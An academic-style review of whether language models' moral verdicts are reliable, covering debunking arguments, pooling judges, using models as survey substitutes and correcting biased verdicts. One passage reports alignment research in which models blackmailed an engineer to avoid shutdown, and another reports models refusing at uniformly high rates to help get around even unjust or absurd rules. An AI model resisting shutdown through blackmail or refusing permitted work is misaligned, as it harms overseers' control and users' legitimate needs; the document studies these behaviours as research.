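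Some of that rise was inevitable, since a more general criterion is easier to meet. The results for small models also suggest that listing relevant points is fairly easy. Llama 3.2, with only 3 billion parameters, covered 81% of the philosophers' points, but its essays met only 54% of the criteria. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that their results don't settle whether models reach their judgements for the right reasons. They also acknowledge that without essays by people, nobody knows what a good human score would be.

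These studies make it likely that models have learned many moral arguments from human text. But the arguments support a verdict only if they help to produce it, and a model can know an argument yet follow a habit instead. For *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar asked models to help people get around rules, some of which were unjust or absurd. According to Lazar, OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate whether or not the rule deserved obedience. He blames their later training, since he thinks they can tell which rules deserve obedience.

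An experimenter can check whether an argument affects a verdict by changing a fact that the argument depends on. If the model says that reporting the friend is wrong because the user should have spoken to him first, the experimenter can add that the user spoke to him three times and he laughed. If the model still condemns the report just as often, the argument probably had little effect on the verdict. If the model condemns it much less often, the argument probably matters, and the debunker has to find a flaw in it.

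### Pooling many judges

A model might also be reliable because it learns from so many people. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed that a majority can be much more accurate than its members. If *n* people independently answer a yes-or-no question, *n* is odd, and each is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

P = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where the sum runs over every majority, from *k* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* people are right. With 101 people who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if a shared bias makes each of them right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time.

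A model benefits from this only if it gives the majority's answer. If 60% of writers condemn an act and the model condemns it in 60% of conversations, the model is no more reliable than one writer chosen at random. Later training can turn a modest majority into a nearly uniform verdict, as in the example of the raters. This makes the model more accurate when the majority is right and less accurate when the majority is wrong.

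Writers are also far from independent. They read the same books, quote one another and grow up with the same customs. If the correctness of any two judges' answers has correlation ρ, then *n* judges provide roughly as much information as

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, 101 judges are worth about nine, and the majority is right about 73% of the time instead of 98%. However many judges we add, they are never worth more than ten. A trillion more words from people with the same background may therefore add very little.

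Pooling people's judgments can make a model's verdicts more accurate overall while making some of them less accurate. Suppose people are independently right 60% of the time on 80 questions and 40% of the time on another 20. A single person gets 56 of the 100 right on average, while a majority of 101 people gets about 79. But the majority is almost always wrong on the 20 questions that people usually get wrong, so a single person does better on those. A good overall record therefore doesn't vindicate the verdict about the friend. If most people who write about informers are afraid of being called one, their fear could bias their judgments and make the question about the friend one that they usually get wrong.

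### Agreement among models

If GPT, Claude and Gemini all give the verdict that reporting the friend is wrong, a user may feel that they have three separate confirmations. Lazar similarly asks what it would imply about moral truth if models trained by different means converged on similar representations of moral concepts.

Two models that were each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and made independent errors would be right about 94% of the time when they agreed, like the two equally reliable traditions. Now suppose that on three quarters of the questions, chosen without regard to whether the first model is right, the second model gives the same answer because both learned it from the same text. On the remaining quarter, its errors are independent. The probability that both are right is 0.8 × (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8) = 0.76, and the probability that both are wrong is 0.2 × (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2)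 = 0.16. When they agree, they are right 0.76/0.92 of the time, or about 83%, which is only three percentage points higher than for one model alone.

Agreement between models can still help answer some debunking arguments. If models from several companies give the same verdict, one company's raters or guidelines probably don't explain it. But all these companies want to avoid offending customers, and some models learn from other models' answers.

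Agreement would mean more if the models had learned from different people. Researchers could train one model only on text written in Hindi and another only on text written in English, leave out translations and AI-generated pages, and use separate groups of raters. If both models condemned the report for similar reasons, neither tradition's share of the corpus would explain the agreement. The writers in both languages would still share an evolutionary history, so this wouldn't answer Street or Joyce.

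### Coherence across the corpus

A large corpus contains mistakes, but also much of what is needed to correct them. If one web page puts Lyon north of Paris, thousands of maps, timetables and travel diaries imply that it is south. A model trained to predict all this text does better by learning where Lyon is than by memorising each sentence. A moral mistake might show up in the same way if it fits badly with people's other beliefs. For example, someone who condemns all informers may also admire an accountant who exposed a pension fraud.

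In *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (2025), Queloz questions whether this works for morality. Truths about the world are systematic, meaning they don't contradict one another and each helps us infer others. A model can use these connections to correct errors and fill gaps in its training text. Queloz argues that moral truths may not fit together this way. Perhaps loyalty and honesty both matter but sometimes require incompatible actions, and no further principle settles every conflict between them. If so, a model that makes its moral views more systematic may lose part of the truth. Queloz concludes that progress will be harder for models in such areas, and people will have to do more of the deliberation themselves.

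This objection still allows some corrections. Even if no principle ranks loyalty above honesty, a model has made a mistake if it permits reporting Lakisha and forbids reporting Emily for the same fraud. Consistency between cases that differ only in irrelevant ways requires much less than a complete moral system. But a model can be highly coherent and still be wrong about everything, since a thoroughly selfish outlook can be coherent.

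Some evidence also suggests that training on a huge corpus doesn't make a model very coherent. Lazar describes work with Ajayi and Chowdhury that used "ladders" of seven statements, each more worth choosing than the one before. A ladder might run from saving one stranger's life to saving a thousand. Models compared every rung with the same 30 other statements. A coherent model should choose a higher rung at least as often as a lower one. The best models scored between 70% and 80% for coherence, but GLM 4.5 Base, a base model, scored only 10%.

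If learning from a large corpus made a model's values coherent, we would expect a base model, which has done little else, to score higher than 10%. But base models are bad at answering questions, so the score may understate how coherent their values are. Lazar's tentative explanation builds on the persona selection view. The models were most coherent on topics close to those covered in their later training, and he suspects that on other topics they fall back on the base model's mix of characters. If he is right, a coherent verdict is better evidence of the character a company selected than of errors cancelling out in the corpus.

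### Training on reasons

Cofnas describes how evolution could have tracked moral truth. Early humans might have used reasoning to work out rules for how people should behave, then enforced them. Over many generations, people disposed to follow the rules would have done better and passed the disposition on to their descendants. Cofnas thinks this probably didn't happen. But something similar happens when a company trains a language model, because people think about how it should behave, write down their conclusions and train it to follow them.

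Anthropic does this with a document it calls a constitution. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that the company intends for its model Claude, and states that the document directly shapes how Claude behaves. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the current version is meant to teach the model how to think and not just what to do.

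*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that this makes a difference. The researchers tested whether a model would reach its goal by doing something plainly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average. When the researchers trained it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations, the rate fell only to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons.

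In a less similar set of examples, a user faced a moral dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. Training on this set reduced misbehaviour as much as training on 28 times as much text about the model's own temptations, and the resulting model also did better on a broader test of its conduct. As one step in preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour rose to 19%. In other experiments, documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

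Training the model to advise other people also improved its own conduct, which suggests that it learned something more general than avoiding certain acts. It may have learned to understand the reasons for avoiding them, or it may have taken on the character of someone who talks thoughtfully and behaves well. Kutasov and colleagues found a sign that this learning was incomplete. The model's answers differed depending on whether they asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think.

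Other evidence suggests that such training often has narrower effects. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports experiments with Tice and colleagues' documents about good and bad AI behaviour. On realistic chat and agent tests, training a model on the good documents gave much the same results as training it on the bad ones. The documents described conduct and weren't designed to teach a constitution, so this result doesn't directly conflict with Anthropic's. But Lindsey, whose team is also at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

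Even if a model absorbs the reasons it learns, its verdicts will be only as good as those reasons. Researchers could test this by training a copy on equally thoughtful defences of bad conduct. If the copy applied those lessons just as widely, training on reasons would be an effective way to pass on somebody's moral views, whether or not they were true. Emergent misalignment suggests that bad lessons can also spread to new situations. But if the developer publishes the reasons, outsiders can at least look for flaws in them, which is harder with a rater's click.

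### Whether a vindication has to assume what it supports

A vindication always depends on some judgement about morality. Anyone who says that the corpus contains good arguments about loyalty has to decide which arguments are good. Condorcet's formula gives opposite results depending on whether people are usually right or usually wrong, and counting votes can't show which they are. Training on a constitution supports a verdict only if the constitution is sound. Anthropic's process even uses the model's own judgement, since the constitution lists "several Claude models" among its authors and Claude rewrote the advice in the training examples.

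Some of this circularity is harmless. We could use other moral claims to test how the model reaches its verdicts, then rely on the results when we assess its verdict about the friend. Similarly, we test a thermometer in melting ice and boiling water, where we already know the temperature, before using it on a patient. It would be useless to include the verdict about the friend in the test, because we would have to assume that it is correct. Testing the model on other claims wouldn't satisfy Joyce, but it may satisfy someone who doubts only the model.

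The right test cases are hard to find. A model can get easy questions right by repeating what everybody says, so its success on them is little evidence of how well it would do on questions where people disagree. Better test cases would be questions that most of the writers in the corpus got wrong.

Researchers could take a model trained only on old text, such as the one whose data end in 1931, and ask it about practices that most people accepted then and almost everyone condemns now. They would record its quick answer, then ask it to work through the arguments available at the time. If reasoning regularly moved the model towards the later view, and seldom moved it away from views that people still hold for good reason, that would be evidence that reasoning from the arguments in a corpus can correct the majority view of the people who wrote it. The researchers would have to assume that the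 later view is better, but they could run the test without assuming an answer to whether to report a friend.

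## Using model verdicts in place of human intuitions

Psychologists and philosophers often ask hundreds of people about invented cases like the footbridge. Psychologists mostly want to know how people judge, while some philosophers also treat the answers as evidence about what is right, or about what a concept such as consent involves. Asking a model is much cheaper, so some researchers have proposed using models' verdicts in place of people's answers. Whether a debunking argument matters here depends on what the researcher wants the verdict for.

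If a researcher only wants to predict how people would answer, the model's verdicts need to match people's, whether or not people are right. If an evolved emotional reaction makes people condemn pushing the man off the footbridge, the model's verdict should be the same, and removing that reaction's effect from the model would make its predictions worse. Influences that people don't share, such as a company's wish to avoid complaints, make the predictions less accurate.

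A philosopher may instead treat a model's agreement with a human intuition as further evidence for the intuition. The agreement adds little if the model learned its verdict from the people it agrees with. Or the philosopher may hope that the model is more reliable than people, which requires it to be free of the distortions that lead them to wrong verdicts.

A model that predicts people's moral verdicts very accurately can't be much more reliable than those people. Suppose people answer 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and the model gives the same answer as they do on 90% of them. On the other 10%, either the people or the model must be right, but not both, so the model answers between 60% and 80% of all the questions correctly.

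### Early results

Dillion, Tandon and colleagues brought the proposal to prominence in 2023 with *Can AI language models replace human participants?* They had GPT-3.5 rate 464 short scenarios from five published papers, including one about stealing a parking space and another about saving someone from a car. Its ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.95. But people condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, while GPT-3.5 did not, and it judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. Dillion and colleagues suggested using models to try out hypotheses and questionnaire items, but expected that models would never fully replace people. Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) replied in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants* that human subjects are indispensable in several ways.

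Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, repeated eight published studies with four models of the time. GPT-4's answers were usually the closest to people's, but how close depended on the subject. Its average answers correlated with people's at 0.96 on when deception is permissible, 0.68 on who caused an outcome and 0.58 on whether someone had validly consented. On causation, Claude 2.1's correlation was −0.01. A researcher who had validated a model on deception would therefore have learned little about how well it predicts people's judgments of causation.

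The models also exaggerated effects found in people. In one of the studies, a company chairman starts a profitable programme without caring about its side effects. In the original experiment, 82% of people said he harmed the environment intentionally when the side effect was harmful, and 23% said he helped it intentionally when it was beneficial. For GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Claude 2.1, the figures were 100% and 0%.

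### High correlation with poor agreement

Correlation measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together, which is compatible with every rating being wrong. Here are some invented ratings on a scale from −4 (extremely immoral) to +4 (extremely moral):

| Act | People's average | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Returning a lost wallet | +3 | +2 |
| Reporting the friend | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Padding the insurance claim | −1.5 | −2.5 |
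| Robbing a charity | −3 | −4 |

The correlation is exactly 1, but the model's ratings are all one point too harsh, and it gives a negative rating to a report that people narrowly approve of. More generally, if *H* is the human rating and the model's rating is always *a* + *bH*, the correlation is 1 for any *a* and any positive *b*.

A set of very good and very bad acts also makes a high correlation easy to achieve. Suppose half the acts have human ratings around +3 and half around −3, with a standard deviation of 1 within each half. A model that gives every good act +3 and every bad act −3 will have a correlation of

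*r* = 3/√(3² + 1²) ≈ 0.95

even though it can't tell a cruel remark from a murder. This doesn't show that GPT-3.5 was so crude, but it does show how little 0.95 rules out.

A later comparison suggests the worry is justified. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) summarises work led by Matthew Grizzard, who compared ratings from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o with the average ratings of 940 people. The models' ratings correlated highly with people's but clearly differed from them in 52 of 60 situations. The models rated bad acts as worse than people did, and good and neutral acts as better. Across the 60 situations, one model used only nine different scores and the other used 16, while the human averages took 57 different values.

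Newer models do better, but a high correlation doesn't guarantee accurate ratings. In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 had the highest correlation with people on 144 scenarios, at 0.97, but its average squared error was 1.00, so it was typically off by nearly a point. The much smaller Qwen-3-32B had an average squared error of only 0.57. For comparison, the average ratings from two random halves of the human sample differed by 0.23 points. On 36 survey questions about family and gender roles, where people in 32 countries disagree much more, GPT-4.1's correlation with national averages was only 0.60.

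### New wordings and familiar cases

A model may do well on published scenarios because its training data included them or papers reporting the results. Dillion and colleagues checked in 2023 that GPT-3.5 had not memorised their scenarios. But even without memorising a scenario, a model can learn what people usually say about that kind of act, then give the usual answer even when a detail has changed.

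Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested this by rewording 30 of the scenarios so that small changes in the text greatly changed the meaning. One original scenario described a person who campaigned to release wrongfully convicted prisoners. People rated this 2.6 on average, and a small version of GPT-4 rated it 3.86. When "wrongfully" was changed to "rightfully", people's average rating fell to −1.35, but the model's only fell to 3.81. Across all 30 scenarios, the four models' ratings had correlations with people's ratings of 0.97 to 0.99 on the original versions and about 0.46 to 0.64 on the reworded ones.

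One of the four models was Centaur, which its developers tuned on psychology experiments to simulate human participants. Its correlation on the reworded scenarios was 0.61, compared with 0.64 for the Llama model it was built from. Much of Centaur's training data concerns learning and decision-making, so it may be a better substitute for human participants in studies of those topics than in studies of morality.

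Dillion and colleagues (2026) object that some of the new sentences were too strange for anybody to judge, such as "Person X rescued a tree from an injured kitten." People found Schröder's new versions more confusing than the originals. On average, the models' error was 1.08 points larger on the new versions. Allowing for people's confusion reduced this gap to 0.63, and also allowing for how much people disagreed reduced it to 0.44, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. Dillion and colleagues also wrote 72 coherent new scenarios, on which the models' correlations with people were between 0.89 and 0.95.

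This reply accounts for much of the gap but probably not all of it. People may disagree about a scenario because it is morally difficult, and a model standing in for people should be able to handle difficult cases. Some of the reworded sentences were also clear. People rated "ran on the course during the marathon in order to win" at 1.22, while the small GPT-4 model rated it at −3.9, slightly worse than taking a shortcut to win. The model apparently treated the sentence as a story about cheating, though nobody in it cheated.

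Schröder and colleagues also cite an argument by Harding and colleagues that a simulation always needs checking against human data, so researchers might as well use the human data. This is too quick, because people can judge a random sample of the cases while the model judges them all. The researcher can then correct the model's average:

estimate = *M*ₐₗₗ + (*H*ₛ − *M*ₛ)

Here *M*ₐₗₗ is the model's average over every case, and *H*ₛ and *M*ₛ are the human and model averages over the sample. Suppose the model's ratings average −1.2 on 500 cases. On a random 50 of them, people's ratings average −0.4 and the model's average −1.3. The model's ratings are 0.9 too harsh on the sample, so the corrected estimate for all 500 is −0.3. This corrects the average for the whole set, but the verdict on any single case may still be far off.

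### One model is not a crowd

A model's answers vary much less than people's, as they did in Garcia and colleagues' study of personal and impersonal harm. When Almeida and colleagues asked how much blame the chairman deserved for harming the environment, the standard deviation was 1.32 for people and averaged 0.30 for the models. In an earlier study, Park and colleagues called this the "correct answer" effect, because a model may answer a contested moral question as uniformly as people answer 2 + 2. Dillion and colleagues had warned in 2023 that a model can act as only a single participant.

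Running the model more often gives a more precise estimate of its average answer, but doesn't bring that average closer to people's. If the model's answers have a standard deviation of 0.3, the average of 500 runs has a standard error of 0.3/√500, or about 0.013, but could still be a point away from people's average.

Low variety also leads to badly planned experiments. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups, a psychologist needs roughly 16/*d*² people in each, where *d* is Cohen's *d*, which rises when answers vary less. If a pilot study on a model gives a *d* of 1, 16 people per group seem to be enough. But if the true figure for people is 0.3, the psychologist needs about 178 per group.

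A better method is to ask the model directly how people's answers vary. Dillion and colleagues' 2026 paper compares several ways of doing this, such as asking what share of people would choose each point on the scale. These questions generally recovered the spread of human answers better than running the model 500 times. Asking Llama 3.3 to play particular people, given details such as their age, religion and education, worked less well. Its answers correlated with those people's real answers at only 0.28.

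The model's confidence is a poor guide to when to trust its predictions. GPT-5's confidence was lower for scenarios on which people disagreed, but it was almost unrelated to how far the model's rating was from the human average.

### The same verdict on different grounds

A psychologist usually wants to know why people give a verdict, and a model can match the verdict without matching the reasons. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* lists the mistake of treating such a match as an explanation. Wu and Dreher (2026) give a good example in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*. In their study, a doctor discovers fraudulent billing and either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. The five models' verdicts, like people's, were generally more favorable to the doctor who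 reported it.

But people thought the doctor who reported the fraud was no keener to help others than the one who kept quiet. The difference was −0.01 on a six-point scale, while the models rated the whistleblower 0.65 to 3.52 points higher. People also rated the whistleblower 0.66 points higher than the silent doctor on wanting to harm a colleague, and the models showed smaller or opposite differences. A researcher who used these models to study why people dislike informers would have missed much of that hostility.

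Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, found a similar difference between the reasons people and models choose for their verdicts. Three leading models matched the majority verdict of human annotators on about 88% to 89% of 500 short cases. In one case, somebody is asked whether they should pay cash at a toll booth, and answers, "No because I stole this car." All three people and all three models rejected the excuse, but two of the people called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model called it morally wrong. Across cases of this kind, people most often called an excuse irrelevant, while the models most often called it morally wrong. The models also appealed to promise-keeping much less than the people did.

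People often disagree about reasons too. When they chose principles to explain why an everyday act was wrong, the average overlap was 0.42 between two people and 0.35 between a person and a model, on a scale from 0 to 1. All five annotators were from Central Europe. The principles a person or model chooses may also not be what produced the verdict. The study shows that matching verdicts are poor evidence of matching reasons, but it doesn't show that the models reached their verdicts in an alien way.

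A difference between people's reasons and the model's matters even to someone who only wants to predict people's verdicts. If people condemn an act because it breaks a promise, and the model classifies it as wrong because it is disrespectful, their verdicts may differ when someone breaks a promise politely.

### Counting one witness twice

Suppose a philosopher finds that most people condemn reporting the friend, and that five models give the same verdict. If the models only repeat what they learned from people, treating their verdicts as further evidence is double counting. For example, say the human result triples the odds that reporting is wrong, from even to 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%. Giving each model's verdict the same weight would raise the odds to 3⁶ to 1, or 729 to 1, and the probability to 99.9%, when it should still be 75%.

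Models probably share much of what they learned, which is a concern when pooling their judgments. In Machidon and colleagues' study, pairs of leading models gave the same verdict in 91% of cases on average, slightly more often than pairs of people did. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) describes a clearer case. On five comparisons that people found hard, two participants agreed only about half the time, but all ten models favoured the same side every time. Agreement among models could therefore make a question look settled when people are almost evenly divided.

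Dillion and colleagues suggested in 2023 that models could provide corroborating evidence after researchers had collected human data. That is reasonable if the question is what people think. A survey of 200 students may be unrepresentative, and the model learned from many other people, although they were unrepresentative in other ways. But if the question is whether an intuition is right, learning that more people share it helps much less, particularly if they all have it because of an influence unrelated to whether it is true.

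A model's disagreement with people can be more informative than its agreement, because it shows that the model isn't merely repeating them. In the consent study that Almeida and colleagues repeated, people rated consent given without careful thought at least as valid as consent given after it, when the person was capable of such thought. GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 all rated the careless person's consent as less valid. Their ratings are closer to the standard view among philosophers and lawyers that valid consent must be autonomous. The models may have learned this view from philosophers and lawyers, so a philosopher who already holds it shouldn't count the models' ratings as independent support for it.

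### Models as better witnesses

Disagreeing with people doesn't make a model more reliable than they are. Llama 2 gave low ratings even to the consent of capable adults who had thought carefully, which is hard to see as moral progress. Anyone who treats a model's verdicts as better evidence than human intuitions needs some reason to think the model avoids a particular human mistake.

*Philosophical Significance of Artificial Intuitions* argues for this use, which it calls "non-predictive" because the model's answers need not resemble people's. Its case study is free will and determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, including our decisions. Participants in studies of free will often misunderstand the scenario. For example, a participant may think that people's decisions make no difference to what they do in a deterministic world. If that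 participant denies that anyone in the scenario is free, the answer is little evidence about whether determinism rules out freedom.

The models understood deterministic scenarios better than human participants did, so their answers were less open to this objection. But their answers still depended heavily on how the question was framed and on the order of the questions. Neither framing nor order bears on whether free will is compatible with determinism, so both are off-track influences. The paper concludes that models must improve substantially before they can serve as better alternatives to people.

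Other human distortions also seem to persist in models, sometimes in stronger form. The older models that Garcia and colleagues studied distinguished personal from impersonal harm, as people do, and Cheung and colleagues found a stronger omission bias in models than in people.

Researchers can use models' better comprehension without trusting the models' verdicts. In Dillion and colleagues' 2026 paper, GPT-5's estimates of how confusing people would find each scenario correlated at 0.81 with people's own ratings. A philosopher could have a model find and rewrite the misleading sentences in a story about determinism, then ask people for their intuitions about the revised story.

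### A checklist for researchers

1. Decide before collecting any answers whether the model is to predict people, add to their evidence or correct them. Good results for one use don't justify another.
2. Check that the model has a stable verdict, and record the exact prompts, model version and settings, as Schröder and colleagues recommend.
3. Write new cases that the model can't have read. Include pairs in which one word changes what is morally at stake, and ask people whether the cases make sense.
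4. Have people judge a random sample of the cases. Report the size and direction of the model's errors as well as the correlation, and compare them with the difference between two halves of the human sample.
5. To study disagreement, ask the model what share of people would give each answer. Never report 500 runs as 500 participants.
6. If the theory is about motives or reasons, measure those too. Test whether they affect the model's verdicts by changing the facts they depend on.
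7. Before adding a model's verdict to human evidence, say what it could have learned that the human participants didn't know. If there is no good answer, give it no extra weight.
8. Before preferring a model's verdict to people's, name the human distortion it is supposed to avoid. Vary that factor for both people and the model, then vary the framing and the order of the questions. The factor should affect people and leave the model's verdict alone, and so should the others.
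9. Publish the model's answers separately from people's, so that readers who distrust the model can set them aside.

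## Correcting a biased verdict without adding a new distortion

A researcher who distrusts a model's verdicts can leave them out of a study, but a developer whose chatbot gives them to users every day will probably want to change them, and some changes are much safer than others.

The safest correction removes a response-form bias. If a model tends to answer "no" however users phrase the question about the friend, averaging its answers over equivalent wordings shows which side it leans toward. The developer can then train the model to take that side regardless of wording. This form-only correction doesn't require anyone to decide whether reporting is wrong, only that the wordings are equivalent. If the average is near zero, though, the model has no stance to restore, and a developer who trains it to pick a side is making a moral choice.

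A substantive correction always involves such a choice, because someone has to decide that a tendency is an error. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, a 2026 commentary, makes this point about inaction. A self-driving car is heading for three pedestrians and could turn and hit one instead. A car biased towards inaction drives on and a corrected car turns, but neither action is neutral. The commentary considers keeping whichever biases work well in practice, but notes that someone would still have to decide which outcomes count as working well. It also extends the argument to the yes–no bias, which seems a mistake, because cancelling a pull towards the word "no" favours neither side of any moral question.

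Lee and colleagues' story about the injured deer shows that a substantive correction can remove a bias according to one moral view and add one according to another. Suppose a model keeps quiet in both versions of 40 out of 100 such stories. A developer who thinks only consequences matter will count all 40 as mistakes and train the model until there are none. Someone who thinks we are more responsible for what we do than for what we allow might accept 25 of the 40, and would regard reducing the number to zero as a new bias.

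Cultural skew raises the same problem. When two traditions disagree about reporting the friend, weighting them equally may produce one verdict and weighting them by the amount of text from each may produce the other, so the developer has to decide which weighting is right. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) warns against pushing models towards a single answer to such dilemmas, which may suppress culturally specific ways of weighing relationships.

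### The regress of correctors

The judgement that a tendency is an error also has an origin that can be questioned. A developer's university may have led her to think that only consequences matter, and a debunker can ask whether that influence tracks moral truth. Any answer relies on another moral judgement, whose origin can be questioned in turn. In 2016 the philosopher Regina Rini published a regress challenge to psychological debunking arguments of this kind. Dale and Saad describe the most general form of the problem. If evolution has led all our values astray, even the choice to tell an AI system to follow the true moral theory, whatever that is, is a moral judgement to which the same argument applies.

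The regress doesn't rule out correction, because we don't have to clear every judgement of suspicion before using it. No inquiry meets that standard, as Vavova argues about perception. An auditor's own accounts could be audited too, but that is no reason to dismiss her findings about a company. We should worry if the same bookkeeper prepared both sets of accounts. Likewise, every corrector's judgement has a history, but a correction does little good if that history includes the influence it is meant to remove, as when raters who like being agreed with try to correct a model's approval-seeking.

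Even an independent corrector will make some verdicts worse. Suppose a model answers 70% of yes-or-no moral questions correctly, a developer answers 80% correctly, and their errors are independent. On average, they disagree on 38 of every 100 questions, and the developer is right on 24 of those, or 63%. If she overrules the model every time they disagree, its accuracy rises to 80%, but 37% of her corrections replace a right answer with a wrong one. If she overrules it only when a second, equally reliable and independent judge agrees with her, she fixes fewer of the model's errors, but the share of bad corrections falls to about 13%.

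### How each method can overshoot

Overcorrection means pushing a tendency past its proper level. If *b*₀ is the tendency before the correction, *b*₁ the tendency afterwards and *t* the target, a correction has overshot when

(*b*₀ − *t*)(*b*₁ − *t*) < 0

that is, when the model has ended up on the other side of the target. Showing this takes two measurements and a defensible target, and many reports of overcorrection have only *b*₁.

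**Rebalanced data.** Developers can add altered copies of training sentences, for instance with the gender changed. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) found that this reduced bias in sentences about male stereotypes but overcorrected sentences about female ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, the remaining imbalance was about 0.03 for the male stereotypes and 0.24 for the female ones. The comparison with uncorrected models shows that this was overcorrection, at least by the paper's own measure of balance. The researchers also fine-tuned a model on the original, unbalanced text. Compared with that model, several of the apparent gains from rebalancing shrank or vanished, because some of the improvement had come from the extra training itself.

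Bhalla and Gligorić found that telling a model in the prompt not to flatter the user reduced approval-seeking only moderately and sometimes backfired. Asking the model to consider what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite worked much better. This brought the effect of the user's suggestion close to zero, and the models still responded to real evidence. The second instruction resembles a form-only correction because it tells the model to ignore the direction of the suggestion, whereas "don't flatter" may bias the model against the user's view.

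**Further training.** *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence. In its method, a model lists the people whom a user's conduct affects, writes ten varied replies, and judges whether each reply is acceptable from the standpoint of the user and of each person listed. Training favours replies that everyone accepts over replies that anyone vetoes. In the story about the friend, the user, the friend and the insurer would each get a veto.

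After this training, the model cleared 34.1% of the forum posters whom the community had blamed, down from 75.0%. It also blamed more people whom the community had cleared, but its verdicts matched the community's better overall. On pairs of stories told from opposite sides, it cleared both narrators 26.6% of the time, down from 62.9%, and blamed both about as often as it cleared both.

How critical the model became depended heavily on the training settings. In the researchers' tuning data, people responding to general requests for advice endorsed what the user was doing 53% of the time. Raising one training parameter from its lowest value to its highest cut the model's rate from 80% to 33%. The rate also fell with more rounds of training, from 83% after the first to 70% after the second and 45% after the third. The stronger runs therefore overcorrected, endorsing users less often than people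 did. The researchers avoided this by choosing settings that brought the model close to the human rate. They acknowledge that this target comes from crowds who don't represent everyone, and that the stakeholders the model imagines may reflect its own stereotypes, which is the bookkeeper problem again.

Matching an average is also a weak test, because a model could endorse half of all users and choose the wrong half. Two of the trained model's replies to the same request took the same side 89% of the time, compared with 51% for replies to different requests. The model was therefore consistent, but it may still have sided with the wrong users.

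Training against one fault can damage a related ability. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) asked models factual questions, then either pushed back without a reason or supplied a reference note. They trained the models to keep correct answers under pressure. On one dataset, Llama 3.1 8B gave in to baseless pressure 32.9 percentage points less often, but it also corrected its mistakes in response to good evidence 48.9 to 53.7 points less often. Qwen3-8B, which gave in least before training, gave in more often afterward on all four datasets. Rewarding both abilities together helped but didn't reliably remove the conflict.

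These were not moral questions, but a similar loss would matter in moral advice. Suppose a model says that reporting the friend is wrong, and the user then mentions that an innocent clerk is about to be sacked for the fraud. A model trained to stand firm might treat this new fact as pressure. The conflict between standing firm and correcting mistakes may depend partly on how much a model can write. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), giving in and self-correction rise and fall together when replies are too short for a model to finish reasoning, but no longer do so when replies can be longer.

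**Changed rubrics.** Developers can change the criteria that decide which replies earn a reward. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors rewarded humility, and the model learned to hedge even when asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to avoid bias by rewarding neutrality. The share of neutral replies to users who said they meant to do something harmful rose from 33% to 96%. But their model told one user who had cheated on a girlfriend that their feelings were valid and that hard times don't define a person's worth, and it didn't mention the cheating. The model had stopped giving verdicts but still reassured people, which a test that counts only explicit verdicts would miss.

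### Models that favour disadvantaged groups

Overcorrection is also a popular explanation for models that favour groups that usually face prejudice. In *Bias in Decision-Making for AI's Ethical Dilemmas*, Xu, Zhu and Yan (2026) tested nine models on four dilemmas in 50,400 trials. The model had to choose whom to drive home on a snowy night, whom to rescue from the sea, whom to throw out of a sinking hot-air balloon, or whom to hit with a car whose brakes had failed. The prompts described the people only by one or two attributes, such as age, race, looks or disability.

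Overall, the models favoured people described as Black, disabled, modestly dressed or good-looking. The five open models favoured African, Black, disabled and androgynous people more strongly than the four closed ones did. Developers may have gone too far in training their models against prejudice. But the study tested only finished models, so we can't tell from it whether later training caused these preferences, and Xu and colleagues suggest that imbalances in the training data may be responsible. Overcorrection also wouldn't explain why the models favoured good-looking people. Some of the preferences may not be errors, since a disabled person stranded in the snow may need the lift more.

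Part of the pattern could be a response-form bias. In the balloon scenario, the models mostly threw out the 70-year-old and the person in luxury clothes, while in the failed-brakes scenario they mostly hit the 8-year-old and the modestly dressed person. In the paper's lists of attributes, "8" and "Modest" come first in their groups, and "70" and "Luxury" come last. "Black" and "Good-looking" also come first. If the prompts kept that order, a preference for the first or last option could account for much of the pattern, though not for the preference for disabled people, who come last in their group. A developer who retrained a model on this evidence to care less about Black people might be adding a prejudice to correct what was only a preference for the first option listed.

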